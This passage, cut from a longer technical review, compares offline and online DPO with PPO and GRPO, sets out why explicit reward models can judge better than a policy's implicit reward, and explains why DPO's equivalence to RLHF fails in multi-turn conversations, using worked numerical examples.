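| NuminaMath, % correct (Lanchantin and colleagues) | 36.4 | 39.6 | 38.8 | all |
| AMC23, % correct (Lanchantin and colleagues) | 28.8 | 32.9 | 33.6 | 85% |

Online DPO and GRPO performed too similarly on mathematics to rank. Both did clearly better than offline DPO on Math500 and NuminaMath, but the AMC23 results were noisier. Refreshing the responses only every 100 updates gave 58.9% on Math500, as good as fully online training. On the safety data of Xu and colleagues, four rounds of iterative DPO made 99.9% of answers safe, slightly more than PPO, but helpfulness stayed at −2.96, compared with 1.69 for PPO.

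CodeContest is the clear exception, where iterative DPO left the model well below its starting score of 15.2% even though the code tests gave nearly perfect labels. The experiment differed from the later mathematics runs in several ways. For the similar APPS task, Xu and colleagues sampled only five programs per problem from the base model, and when all five failed they used a solution from the dataset as the preferred response. Lanchantin and colleagues skipped problems for which the model's answers were all right or all wrong, so every preferred response was the model's own. Xu and colleagues also stopped DPO after one pass through the code data because training had made the model worse, whereas they ran PPO for 16 passes. Nobody varied these choices separately, so the cause of the failure remains uncertain.

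Fresh responses may also reduce likelihood displacement. Lanchantin and colleagues added a supervised term, one of the remedies for displacement, to online DPO on mathematics. The term did not help, which they explain by noting that the probability of preferred responses had not fallen much without it.

They also tried changing what online DPO learns from each group of responses. One version paired every correct answer with every incorrect one, and another added the GRPO loss to the DPO loss. Neither made a substantial difference, so the exact form of the loss mattered little in these runs once the responses and labels were the same.

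*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about offline losses. It compared 20 variants of DPO on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, training each five times. No variant did significantly better than ordinary DPO, which averaged 49.8%. The paper estimates that the choice of DPO loss changes the score by about 1 point, and the broader choice of training paradigm by about 10.

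However, the test could have detected only large improvements. The reported spread in ordinary DPO's score was 2.3 points. If this is the standard deviation between runs, a variant would have needed a lead of about 6 points to pass the paper's strict threshold. The result is therefore evidence only against claims that a new loss greatly improves DPO.

### Tuning, data, computation and judges

Defenders of DPO can object that many comparisons use poor settings. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (Mahadik, 2026) trained models from one family at several sizes over a dense grid of settings, and found that results depend strongly on hyperparameters such as the learning rate and β. The settings with the lowest validation loss often did not have the best benchmark scores, so a researcher who tunes DPO by its loss can easily underrate it.

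The objection partly applies to Xu and colleagues, who used a single learning rate for DPO, although they varied the batch size and tried three values of β. It applies less to Tang and colleagues, who tried several learning rates, penalties and training lengths for offline training but only one fixed configuration for online training, and still found that online training performed better. Poor settings can also hurt PPO, as its fall to 18.0% on APPS shows. Some early results favoring DPO may have come from poorly tuned PPO.

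Weak datasets are another possible explanation. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) kept the DPO training procedure fixed and compared public preference datasets. Its curated mixture, UltraMix, did better than larger individual datasets, so better data can improve offline DPO. But the curation relied on reward scores for the responses, which brought a separate scorer back into the process before training. Better data also helps PPO. In Ivison and colleagues' experiments, UltraFeedback was the best dataset for both methods, and PPO's lead over DPO on it was among the largest.

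Unequal computation is harder to dismiss. Ivison and colleagues gave DPO and PPO the same labels, but PPO also trained a reward model and generated new text. Tang and colleagues deliberately compared policies at equal KL divergence rather than equal computation. *DDO-RM* (2026), which proposes another method based on a reward model, sets out a fairer standard for comparing such methods, with the same reward model, prompts and text-generation budget for each. None of the experiments above uses the money offline DPO saves on generation to buy more labelled pairs, although a developer with a fixed budget has to choose between the two.

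The semi-online runs of Lanchantin and colleagues show that part of this overhead is avoidable, because a generating model that stays the same for many updates can write the responses for all of them in parallel. DPO also trains on only two responses per prompt at each step, which takes less memory than training on the whole group, as GRPO does.

Judges that favour long answers could exaggerate the advantage of online training on open-ended questions. The reward model that Lanchantin and colleagues used had this bias. They tried to limit its effect by choosing checkpoints with a length-adjusted reward and using a version of AlpacaEval that corrects for length. A model could also score higher with a judge while getting worse at other tasks. Online DPO on everyday user requests raised the Arena-Hard score from 27.8 to 50.4 but lowered accuracy on Math500 from 47.4% to 35.0%. Training on user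 requests and mathematics problems together raised both results, to 57.1 on Arena-Hard and 57.3% on Math500.

Online DPO beat offline DPO by 5 points on Math500. A judge's bias toward longer responses cannot explain this difference, because the checker only compares the final answer with the correct one. In the experiments of Ivison and colleagues, PPO's most consistent gains were on coding tasks, which are scored with tests. The advantage of fresh responses is therefore real in these settings, but the 30-point difference on AlpacaEval does not reliably indicate how large it is elsewhere.

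### DPO in current training recipes

DPO remains common despite these results. *When Data is the Algorithm* calls it the most widely adopted approach to preference-based alignment, which is consistent with the recent models on Lambert's list.

The report on *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a family of open models with up to 70 billion parameters, describes tests of offline DPO, online DPO and several combinations of the two, all starting from a supervised fine-tuned model. The developers also tested a length-normalised version, which divides each response's log ratio by its number of tokens so that long responses do not dominate. For each method they searched over learning rates, β and batch sizes, the kind of tuning that Mahadik recommends. They treat offline and online DPO as methods that can work together, while the research comparisons mostly treat them as alternatives.

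*Sequent-Prover* (2026) trains models to write formal reasoning that a logic solver can check. It compares models after supervised fine-tuning with models after DPO, at 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters. DPO hardly changed which problems the models could solve. At 4 billion parameters, both versions solved the same 7,213 problems at least once, while DPO alone solved another 25 and supervised fine-tuning alone another 8. But the DPO models were more reliable, and more often solved a problem on all four attempts. This experiment did not compare DPO with reinforcement learning, so it does not show whether PPO or GRPO would improve the models more.

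Reinforcement learning is better established on tasks where a program can check the answer. Lanchantin and colleagues cite DeepSeek-R1, which used GRPO at scale on such tasks and also trained on open-ended ones. Their own results suggest that online DPO could be an alternative for models with 8 billion parameters. A developer who chose online DPO would still need the checker or reward model and would still have to generate new responses during training. The main simplification would be not needing the reinforcement-learning algorithm.

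## Why a separate reward model can judge better than the policy itself

Online DPO with a reward model beats offline DPO even when both start from the same human labels. This is puzzling because the reward model's information about people's preferences comes only from those labels. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) states the puzzle using the data-processing inequality, a rule from information theory that processing data can lose information about its source but cannot add any. Fitting a reward model to the labeled pairs and scoring fresh responses with it are both processing steps, so neither can add information about people's preferences, and the improvement needs another explanation.

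### When the detour changes nothing

Swamy and colleagues distinguish global from local reward models. A global reward model takes a whole response and outputs one number. A local reward model adds up a policy's log probabilities for the tokens in the response. DPO's implicit reward is local, with the reference policy's log probabilities subtracted.

Swamy and colleagues prove that RLHF and fitting the policy directly to the preference pairs give the same policy when the global reward model and the policy can express the same set of reward functions and training minimises every loss exactly. Both methods minimise the same loss over the same set of functions, so they find the same reward. Reinforcement learning then finds the policy closest, in KL divergence, to the optimum for that reward. The policy network can represent that optimum, so reinforcement learning returns it.

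This first theorem has no reference policy and replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for randomness. A second theorem restores the reference policy but also assumes that the network can represent the best unrestricted policies. Swamy and colleagues also prove a similar result for demonstrations. The SPIN method treats an expert's answer as preferred and the model's own answer as rejected. A linear version makes the same average update as supervised fine-tuning because the terms from the model's own answers average to zero.

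Neither theorem about preferences requires many labels or good coverage. But when several reward functions fit the labels equally well, the theorems show only that the two methods have the same set of optima, and training can still lead the methods to different optima in that set.

### The gap in a controlled experiment

Swamy and colleagues looked for the gap by training Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They kept conditions nearly the same for the policy and the reward model, starting both from the same fine-tuned checkpoint and training them on the same set of about 93,000 preference pairs. The reward model had a linear layer in place of the output over tokens.

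They used the same DPO loss and settings for offline and online training. For the online runs, the policy generated 25 summaries per post in a single batch, and the summaries that the reward model scored highest and lowest formed a new pair. Online DPO started from the same checkpoint as offline DPO and trained for the same number of steps, but its win rate was about 10 to 12 points higher, with GPT-4o as the judge.

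Online training also improved a policy already trained with offline DPO, and it needed no new human labels. It also did better on an objective that combines fit to the preference data with the KL penalty, which was measured to check that the policies were not merely exploiting GPT-4o's biases.

### Explanations that fall short

Tang and colleagues ruled out other explanations and concluded that fresh samples are valuable in themselves. Fresh samples do seem to matter in practice, since *Humanline* (2025) reports that PPO on a fixed dataset performs about as well as offline DPO. But Swamy and colleagues object that the labels on fresh samples come from a reward model trained on the old pairs. In principle, one could use that model to score every possible response and compute the optimal policy without sampling. This shows that the samples add no information, but they could still make it easier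 to find a good policy, because no computer could score every possible response for a real language model.

**Offline DPO fails to stay close to the reference policy.** Swamy and colleagues accept that this contributes to the gap, but adding a KL penalty on fresh responses, as HyPO does, closes only part of it, and SimPO, which has no reference policy, also does well on several benchmarks. They add that their online and offline runs used the same regulariser. This is weaker than it looks, because the DPO loss constrains the policy mainly on the responses it trains on, and those differed between the runs.

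The evidence counts against the idea that online training is an easier optimisation problem. Online and offline training use the same loss and settings. Redundant samples can still reduce the computation needed to find a solution, much as extra filled-in squares make a Sudoku easier even when the original clues determine the answer. But when Swamy and colleagues tested this by adding prompts from the supervised fine-tuning data, which nearly tripled the online training set, the win rate barely changed. The original prompts may already have supplied enough samples.

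**Reward models can learn from a wider range of data.** The human comparisons covered summaries from many policies, and a reward model might learn from such varied data better than a policy does. To test this, the researchers built a narrow dataset in which the fine-tuned model wrote both summaries in every pair and GPT-4o chose the winner. Online DPO starting from the fine-tuned model then only matched offline DPO, as one would expect when the reward model relabels the same kind of summary. But online DPO still improved the policy that offline DPO had produced.

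**Reward models generalise better to unfamiliar responses.** Swamy and colleagues found evidence for this when they compared a global model, a local model without a reference policy, and DPO's implicit reward. On held-out human comparisons, the global model predicted preferences best and DPO's implicit reward worst. The ranking was the same when each model picked the best of a large number of summaries. Better generalisation cannot be the whole explanation, however, because the global model was also better on the held-out comparisons, which were familiar data.

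### Judging can be easier than producing

Swamy and colleagues favour an explanation based on a generation-verification gap, which exists when checking an answer is simpler than producing one. In their maze example, judging a route only requires checking that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while producing one requires a policy that specifies which way to turn in every cell.

In the experiments, a network of the same size can represent either the judge or the policy, so based only on the number of possible functions, both should need the same amount of data. The explanation therefore needs a second premise, that neural networks learn simple functions from fewer examples than complicated ones. Several lines of research support this premise, but nobody has established exactly why it holds.

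If both premises are true, RLHF first finds a fairly simple reward function that fits the labels. Reinforcement learning then returns a policy that is optimal for that reward function, so RLHF considers only policies that are optimal for some simple reward function. DPO searches among all policies, including many that fit the same labels but aren't optimal for any simple reward function. The 2026 version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* describes the benefit of RLHF's narrower search as needing less data than offline training.

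A third theorem supports this description. It covers reward models restricted to a chosen set of simple functions, and assumes that the policy network can represent the optimal policy for the learned reward and that the best restricted policy corresponds to a reward in the set. Under these assumptions, RLHF finds the policy that best fits the preference data among those optimal for a reward in the set. DPO would find the same policy if developers could apply the same restriction to its policies, but Swamy and colleagues know of no practical way to do this without first fitting a reward model.

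DPO also fits a reward, since every policy has one, but a policy's token scores are Q-values. Q-values depend on everything that may follow and can take more labels to learn than the reward, as Shi and colleagues proved for sparse rewards. A simple formula converts Q-values into a policy, so learning them from the labels is no easier than learning the policy directly. Converting a reward into Q-values, however, requires solving the whole reinforcement-learning problem.

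### Shrinking the gap

The first evidence that summaries are easier to judge than to write is that reward models much smaller than the policy picked the best of N summaries almost as well as reward models the same size as the policy. Much larger reward models did no better. This fits the idea that judging summaries is simple, although noisy labels could also limit the gains from a larger model.

Swamy and colleagues then predicted that, if the generation-verification gap causes the advantage of online training, the advantage would disappear on tasks where producing an answer is no harder than judging it. They built two such tasks to test this.

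In one experiment, the models wrote two-word summaries, with a limit of 5 tokens instead of 53. So few tokens follow each one in these summaries that the Q-values are nearly as simple as the reward. GPT-4o wrote and ranked the training pairs. Online DPO improved the offline DPO policy's win rate by about 1 point at most.

The other task used a more complicated reward. It scored summaries with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words of a human-written summary appear in the same order in the model's summary. A perfect judge would have to know the human summary for every post, and a model that knew it could write it out. Online DPO gave no improvement on this task. A second pass of offline DPO raised the score slightly, so the first policy had not reached the limit of the task.

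These results also weaken the claim that fresh samples are valuable in themselves, because the samples were just as fresh in the tasks where they did not help. But explanations other than the generation-verification gap also fit the results. There are far fewer possible two-word summaries than full-length ones, so a fixed dataset covers more of what the policy might write, and the coverage theory of Song and colleagues also predicts a smaller advantage for online training. With ROUGE-L, the reward model has to predict the wording of a summary it is not shown, so any explanation that depends on accurate labels would also predict little gain.

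The account makes testable predictions. Online training should not have a large advantage on tasks where judging is as complicated as producing. The advantage should also disappear with unlimited preference data, because enough comparisons would determine the best policy everywhere, and even a perfect judge would add nothing. When Swamy and colleagues trained on smaller fractions of their dataset, the advantage stayed at roughly 10 to 12 points. They argue that the data needed to determine the policy probably far exceed the data available. That is plausible, but it leaves the prediction about unlimited data untested. They also expect a larger advantage on tasks that require longer planning.

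Another difficulty is that nobody has measured the complexity of the reward function or the optimal policy for a real task. Without an independent measure, researchers can explain an unexpected result by changing their minds about which was simpler. Swamy and colleagues suggest that mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside networks, could provide such a measure.

### The implicit reward on unfamiliar data

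In an earlier study, *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) trained three models on each of three preference datasets, once with DPO and once as an explicit reward model. They tested how often DPO's implicit reward and the explicit reward model ranked pairs correctly, both on held-out pairs from the training dataset and on five other datasets. The table averages their results over the three training datasets.

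| Model | Same dataset, implicit | Same dataset, explicit | Other datasets, implicit | Other datasets, explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 73.4% | 74.5% | 60.3% | 64.0% |
| Gemma-7B | 78.8% | 77.8% | 66.1% | 67.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 77.8% | 77.6% | 64.1% | 67.3% |

The explicit and implicit rewards were about equally accurate on data like their training data. Across the tests on data that differed from it, the implicit reward was less accurate than the explicit one by 3 points on average and by 7 at most. It was still less accurate when Lin and colleagues changed only the prompts or only the model that wrote the responses.

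The implicit reward was sometimes more accurate. When Gemma-2B was trained on conversations from Chatbot Arena, the implicit reward beat the explicit reward by about 1 point on two of the five other datasets, and averaged 60.1% against 56.3% on RewardBench, a collection of tests for reward models. After training on either of the other two training datasets, the explicit reward led on RewardBench by 6 to 7 points.

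### Does judging require learning to produce?

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) proves that a DPO model does not have to learn to produce good responses in order to recognise them. This counts against a natural explanation for these differences, which is that the model has to learn both tasks because raising the implicit reward of a good response also raises its probability.

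Suppose we want every correct response to have an implicit reward at least δ higher than every incorrect one. A policy can achieve this while making correct responses at most exp(δ/β) times as probable as before. With δ = 1 and β = 0.1, that factor is about 22,000. If the reference policy produces a correct response once in a trillion attempts, the new policy may still produce one only once in about 45 million, even though its implicit reward ranks every pair correctly.

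Razin and colleagues tested this on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point exactly once and return to the start. Checking such a route is easy, but computer scientists widely believe that finding one is hard in general. They trained Pythia-1B on pairs of a valid and an invalid route. The implicit reward ranked 99.3% of the test pairs correctly and the explicit reward 98.0%, yet the DPO model wrote no valid routes.

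This conflicts with part of Swamy and colleagues' account, in which the generation-verification gap explains why global reward models are more accurate on held-out pairs. Razin and colleagues accept that the gap may still explain differences between the policies that DPO and RLHF produce.

The conflict may also be narrower. In the route task, the reference policy almost never succeeds, so an early token hardly changes the chance of a correct answer, and the Q-values of early tokens are nearly equal. The policy can keep the probabilities of those tokens unchanged and adjust the ones near the end, where it only has to check the route. In contrast, a summarization model often writes good summaries, so the Q-values of its early tokens do differ. The theorem proves that a suitable policy exists, but it does not establish how many labels a network needs to find it.

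### Reliance on surface wording

Razin and colleagues propose a different cause, which follows from how each reward changes during training. An explicit reward model converts the text into an internal representation, a list of numbers that reflects much of its meaning, and computes the score from that. If only the final layer changes, a training step on one pair changes the score of another response y by an amount proportional to

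h(y) · ( h(preferred) − h(rejected) )

where h is the representation of the prompt and response, and the dot multiplies matching entries and adds them up. The score rises if y resembles the preferred response more than the rejected one, even if y has no words in common with either.

The implicit reward also depends on which tokens the responses contain. Suppose the only training pair prefers "Yes" to "No", and the test pair is "Sure" and "Never". If the representations stay fixed, the DPO loss depends only on the output vectors for "Yes" and "No", so training changes only those. The probabilities of "Sure" and "Never" change by the same factor, and their implicit rewards remain equal. Razin and colleagues prove that, with fixed representations, the implicit reward's accuracy stays at 50% on all pairs of unseen one-token responses, however long training continues. An explicit reward can rank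 such pairs correctly if the representations separate good responses from bad ones.

The implicit reward can do worse than chance on longer responses. Words that fit the same place in a sentence compete for probability, so making one expression of agreement more likely can make another less likely.

Razin and colleagues saw this when they trained four small models to prefer agreement with a statement to disagreement, using eight handwritten responses. The explicit and implicit rewards both ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit reward was still perfect, but the implicit reward was right only about 2% of the time. This test was extreme, because a model can fit eight responses without learning much beyond their wording.

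They then trained six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on ordinary datasets. All the weights could change, so this experiment didn't rely on the simplification in the theory. The table shows average accuracy.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Held-out UltraFeedback | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | The same responses, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
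| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | Held-out RewardMATH | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Mathematics from RewardBench | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | UltraFeedback variants and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The explicit reward generalized better to new wording, as the theory predicts. For example, the implicit reward's accuracy fell from 97.2% to near chance on mathematics from another benchmark. But the implicit reward was 10 points more accurate when models trained on general chat judged mathematics and code. Reliance on tokens does not explain this advantage, and Razin and colleagues leave its cause to future work.

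They also ruled out two simpler causes of the difference: the implicit reward's use of representations from the middle of a response, and its subtraction of the reference policy's log probability.

The two studies disagree in places. On held-out UltraFeedback pairs, Razin and colleagues found a gap of almost 11 points, while Lin and colleagues found gaps of between 0 and 3. Tuning within the usual range is unlikely to explain the difference, since DPO's accuracy varied only from 78.1% to 80.5% across the settings Lin and colleagues tried for Gemma-7B. Lin and colleagues also found the opposite pattern on reasoning. After training on UltraFeedback, their explicit reward scored 83.0% on RewardBench's reasoning questions, compared with 71.7% for the implicit reward. The advantage of explicit rewards on reworded chat responses is therefore better established than either method's advantage in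 a new domain.

Explicit reward models also outperformed a DPO model's implicit reward on *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of how well reward models generalise across different preferences. The implicit reward of an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model trained with DPO ranked 55.4% of pairs correctly, while four explicit reward models of similar size scored between 61.9% and 70.0%. These models had different training data, so the comparison doesn't show whether the type of reward caused the gap.

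Remedies for likelihood displacement can also make the policy's implicit reward less accurate. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) tested several variants of DPO on UltraFeedback and on two datasets not used in training. DPO with a supervised term and DPOP, which penalises any fall in the preferred response's probability, lost more accuracy than the other variants.

### Labelling new responses with the policy's own reward

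A less accurate judge may still be good enough to label new data. Lin and colleagues tested this by training Gemma-2B with DPO on UltraFeedback, then having it write eight responses to each new prompt. They used either the implicit or the explicit reward to pick the best and worst responses for another round of DPO. These are the length-corrected win rates against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval.

| Judge | Before DPO | After DPO | After one round of new labels | After two rounds |
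|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit reward | 5.9% | 10.1% | 11.0% | 11.1% |
| Explicit reward | 5.9% | 10.1% | 13.6% | 13.9% |

The implicit reward improved the model, but only a little over a quarter as much as the explicit reward did. Swamy and colleagues found a similar result for summaries. Using a DPO policy's implicit reward to choose among its own samples raised the win rate, but a global reward model was significantly better at ranking them.

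It may seem surprising that a policy can improve by learning from its own judgement. The formula for the RLHF optimum suggests one reason. Suppose a second round uses the first-round policy π₁ as its reference policy, keeps the same β, and optimises the implicit reward r̂ from the first round exactly. The result is

π₂(y|x) ∝ π₁(y|x) · exp( r̂(x, y) / β ) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp( 2 r̂(x, y) / β )

This is the policy that a single round would have produced with β halved, though real training with the best and worst of eight responses only approximates the formula. Self-labelling moves the policy further in the same direction, which helps if the first round stopped too early and r̂ remains accurate on the new responses. An explicit reward model can correct the direction, because it generalises from the same labels in a different way.

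Implicit rewards have another advantage when labels are expensive. They are sums over tokens, so they also score each step of a response. According to *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026), developers can get these step scores from labels that only mark whole responses as correct or incorrect. Explicit models that judge individual steps rely on step labels or datasets of pairs, which are more expensive to collect.

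Skipping the explicit reward model saves only a modest amount of compute when judging whole responses. Lin and colleagues needed about 12 GPU-hours to train a 2-billion-parameter reward model on UltraFeedback, and roughly twice as long for DPO, which they ran for two passes through the data instead of one. Scoring with the implicit reward also takes more compute than scoring with an explicit model of the same size, because every score requires log probabilities from both the trained policy and the reference policy.

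## Why the proof does not carry over to conversations with several turns

The proof that DPO and RLHF share an optimum assumes one response per prompt. In a conversation, the user writes back, and that reply affects how well the rest of the conversation goes. More labels, a larger network or longer training can make the other premises closer to true, but they don't let the model control what the user writes.

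### A conversation as states, messages and replies

Researchers usually describe a conversation as a Markov decision process, a standard model for a series of choices with partly random consequences. In *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (Xiong, Shi and colleagues, 2024), the prompt x is the first state, s₁. At turn h, the policy takes the state s_h, which is the whole conversation so far, as input and generates a message a_h. A user or a tool then sends a reply o_h, drawn from a distribution P(o_h | s_h, a_h) that the policy cannot change. The message and the reply are added to the state for the next turn. After H messages, the transcript τ = (x, a₁, o₁, …, a_H) receives a single reward u(τ).

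Raters compare two transcripts that start from the same prompt, and their choices follow the Bradley-Terry model with u as the score. The RLHF objective becomes

E[ u(τ) − β Σ_h KL( π(·|s_h) ‖ π_ref(·|s_h) ) ]

where the average covers both the policy's messages and the random replies. The penalty applies only to the messages.

Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, explain why raters should see whole transcripts instead of judging each message separately. Usually a chatbot should answer a question directly. If it lacks the information to answer well, asking for details may be better, but a rater can hardly tell without seeing the user's reply and how the chatbot uses it.

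### Why many tokens do no harm

A single response already involves a choice for each token, so a long series of steps is not a problem in itself. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) shows this by deriving DPO again, token by token. Each token is an action, and the next state is the existing text with that token added, so the policy's choice fully determines the next state.

The derivation uses the value V(s) of an unfinished text s, which is the most that the RLHF objective can still yield from that point. This is the Q-value q* of the latest token in s, which the exponential average given earlier calculates backwards from the rewards of finished responses. Under the optimal policy, the implicit reward of a token is the change in value it brings:

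β log( π*(token | s) / π_ref(token | s) ) = V(s + token) − V(s)

Adding these changes over a whole response cancels every intermediate value and leaves r(x, y) − V(x). Two responses to the same prompt share V(x), so it cancels when we compare them, as β log Z(x) did in the original proof.

The earlier two-token example shows the cancellation. Its reward is 2 for ending in "good", which is 90% likely after X and 20% likely after Y. Under the optimal policy, the implicit rewards are 0.40 for X and 0.09 for "good" after X, compared with −0.68 for Y and 1.18 for "good" after Y. Each response's implicit rewards total 0.49, which is the reward of 2 minus the opening value of 1.51.

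Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues also prove that DPO can represent any rewards for individual tokens, up to changes that affect neither the optimal policy nor people's choices between complete responses. In an informal test, they took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and changed the salary to 250,000 and the job to a management position. A DPO model's implicit reward dropped at the changed words and stayed about the same elsewhere, although the model had been trained only on labels for whole summaries. They also used beam search, which keeps several candidate continuations at each step and extends the most probable ones. Keeping five candidates raised the win rate by 10 to 15%, but keeping more made summaries much longer and worse.

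The same paper offers a harmless explanation for some likelihood displacement. The implicit reward, averaged over responses from the reference policy, equals −β · KL(π_ref ‖ π), which is negative whenever the policy differs from the reference. Developers often fine-tune the reference policy on the preferred responses, so those responses should lose probability on average even if training goes perfectly.

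The proof by Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues assumes that the policy's action determines the next state. They name multi-turn conversations and web-browsing agents as promising uses of their result, but Lang and colleagues object that a true multi-turn method must also handle the tokens a human writes between the model's turns.

### What a random reply adds

Suppose the user writes the second word in the two-token example, with the same probabilities as the reference policy. The opening X is then worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 instead of 1.91, and Y is worth 0.4 instead of 0.82. When the policy writes the second word, it can make "good" more likely, and the exponential average in V accounts for this. It cannot do this when the user writes the word, so an ordinary average applies.

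For a full conversation, let Q_h(s_h, a_h) be the value after the policy sends a message but before the reply arrives. After the last message it is the reward u(τ). Earlier, it is the ordinary average of the next state's value over the possible replies:

Q_h(s_h, a_h) = E[ V_{h+1}(s_{h+1}) ]

At each turn, the optimal policy satisfies the same equation as before:

β log( π*(a_h | s_h) / π_ref(a_h | s_h) ) = Q_h(s_h, a_h) − V_h(s_h)

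The next step is to add this up over all the turns. When replies are certain, Q_h equals V_{h+1} and the intermediate values cancel. When they are random, something remains for every reply:

Σ_h β log( π*(a_h | s_h) / π_ref(a_h | s_h) ) = u(τ) − V₁(x) + Σ_{h<H} ( E[ V_{h+1} ] − V_{h+1} )

The total implicit reward is the transcript's reward minus the opening value, plus a luck term for each reply. The luck term is the value expected before the reply minus the value after it. If the reply is better than expected, the term is negative, which removes from the implicit reward the part of the outcome that was not due to the policy. The term is positive if the reply is worse than expected.

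The opening value still cancels between two transcripts with the same prompt, but the luck terms remain because each transcript has its own replies. Xiong and colleagues derive the same remainder and show that, at least 90% of the time, it is at most four times the square root of the summed variances of the replies' effects on value. DPO on whole transcripts leaves out the luck terms, so it credits the model's messages for lucky replies.

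Enough data would not remove the effect of the luck terms, even though they average zero over the possible replies. It would if the chance of winning a comparison rose linearly with reward. But the chance follows a logistic curve, so averaging choices over lucky and unlucky transcripts gives a different answer from averaging the rewards.

### An opening that usually works

Suppose a model can open a conversation in two ways. Opening A is a joke that 80% of users enjoy, for a reward of 2, and 20% find insulting, for a reward of −10. Opening B is a plain greeting with a reward of 0. After the user replies, the model has no further choices. A's average reward is 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 10 = −0.4, so B is better.

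| Transcript | Reward | Luck term | Implicit reward at the RLHF optimum, plus the opening value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, user enjoys the joke | 2 | −2.4 | −0.4 |
| A, user takes offence | −10 | +9.6 | −0.4 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At the RLHF optimum, A's implicit reward is therefore 0.4 below B's, whichever reply arrives.

DPO learns from raters who compare a transcript that opens with A to one that opens with B. They prefer the successful joke to the greeting in σ(2), or 88%, of cases, and the insulting one in about one case in 22,000. Overall, A wins

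0.8 × 0.881 + 0.2 × 0.00005 = 0.705

of the comparisons. The policy controls only the opening, so DPO can fit only one gap in implicit reward between A and B, and the loss is lowest where σ(gap) = 0.705. That gap is +0.87. Comparisons between two transcripts that both open with A cannot correct it, since both have the same implicit reward.

With β = 1 and a reference policy that uses the two openings equally often, the results are:

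| Policy | Implicit-reward gap, A minus B | Probability of A | Average reward | Average reward minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0 | 0.50 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| RLHF optimum | −0.40 | 0.40 | −0.16 | −0.18 |
| DPO on whole transcripts | +0.87 | 0.70 | −0.28 | −0.37 |

DPO makes the policy worse than it was before training. With β = 0.1, the RLHF optimum opens with the joke 2% of the time, while the DPO policy does so more than 99.9% of the time. Every other premise of the proof holds here: the labels are unlimited and follow the Bradley-Terry model, the policy class is unrestricted, and DPO fully minimizes its loss.

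The error arises because a label records which transcript won but not by how much. If the insult scored −100 instead of −10, A's average reward would fall to −18.4, but DPO's gap would stay at +0.87. DPO can also underrate an opening. One that scores −2 in 80% of conversations and +10 in the rest is better than B on average, yet DPO gives it a gap of −0.87.

The error shrinks as the outcomes get closer together, because the logistic function is nearly straight over small gaps. If all the rewards in the example were ten times smaller, A's average would be −0.04 and DPO would fit −0.025, which is inaccurate but has the right sign. DPO on transcripts may therefore do little harm in conversations where replies change the outcome only slightly.

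One could also defend DPO's choice, since a user who compared the two conversations would prefer the one with the joke 70% of the time, and a developer might reasonably want the opening that wins most often. Lang and colleagues, for example, seek a policy that people prefer to any other, and do not assume a hidden reward. But standard RLHF maximises average reward, in which one very bad conversation can outweigh several good ones. DPO and RLHF therefore have different optima here, even if a developer prefers DPO's.

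### Scoring the transcript, then averaging

A reward model that scores whole transcripts avoids the error because its input includes the user's reply. With unlimited labels, it learns scores of 2, −10 and 0, up to a shared constant. Reinforcement learning then runs many conversations. Those that open with A score 2 in 80% of cases and −10 in the rest, for an average of −0.4. RLHF reaches the correct optimum because it turns the choices into rewards before averaging over replies, whereas DPO in effect averages the choices first.

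A separate reward model does not by itself keep RLHF from making the same mistake as DPO. If the reward model were given only the opening, it would fit the same +0.87.

RLHF also needs accurate estimates of rare losses, because it favours B only if the reward model scores the insult below −8. Raters prefer an outcome with a reward of −8 to the greeting about once in 3,000 comparisons, and one with a reward of −10 about once in 22,000, so a small dataset of direct comparisons would hardly distinguish them. Comparisons with transcripts of intermediate quality could help, because reward gaps add up under the Bradley-Terry model.

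The user's replies must be realistic too. Developers can run the conversations with real users or with another model that plays the user. If the simulated user took offence 15% of the time instead of 20%, A's average reward would be +0.2 and RLHF would choose the joke. The two-stage method therefore avoids DPO's error, but its result depends on the reward model and the source of replies, and developers can improve both.

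### Repair 1: a different penalty

*Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) attributes the problem to the partition function. In a multi-turn task, this function depends on the current state, so the paper argues that it cannot cancel. The paper's method, DMPO, changes the penalty to make the partition function constant.

Instead of comparing the policies' choices at each state, DMPO compares how often the policies visit each combination of state and message. This quantity is the state-action occupancy measure, d^π(s, a). It gives the visit at turn t, counting from 0, a weight in proportion to γᵗ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. If developers could choose the occupancy measure freely, the best one would be

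d*(s, a) = d_ref(s, a) · exp( r(s, a) / β ) / Z

with the same Z for every state. A long transcript would still add up more copies of log Z than a short one, so Shi, Yuan and colleagues also divide each transcript's discounted reward by the sum of its discount weights. They call this length normalisation. The unknown reply probabilities cancel from the ratio of the two occupancy measures, and the result is a DPO loss in which the log ratio at turn t has the weight

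φ(t, T) = γᵗ · (1 − γ^(T−t)) / (1 − γ^T)

for a transcript of T messages. With γ = 0.9 and four messages, the weights are 1, 0.71, 0.45 and 0.21.

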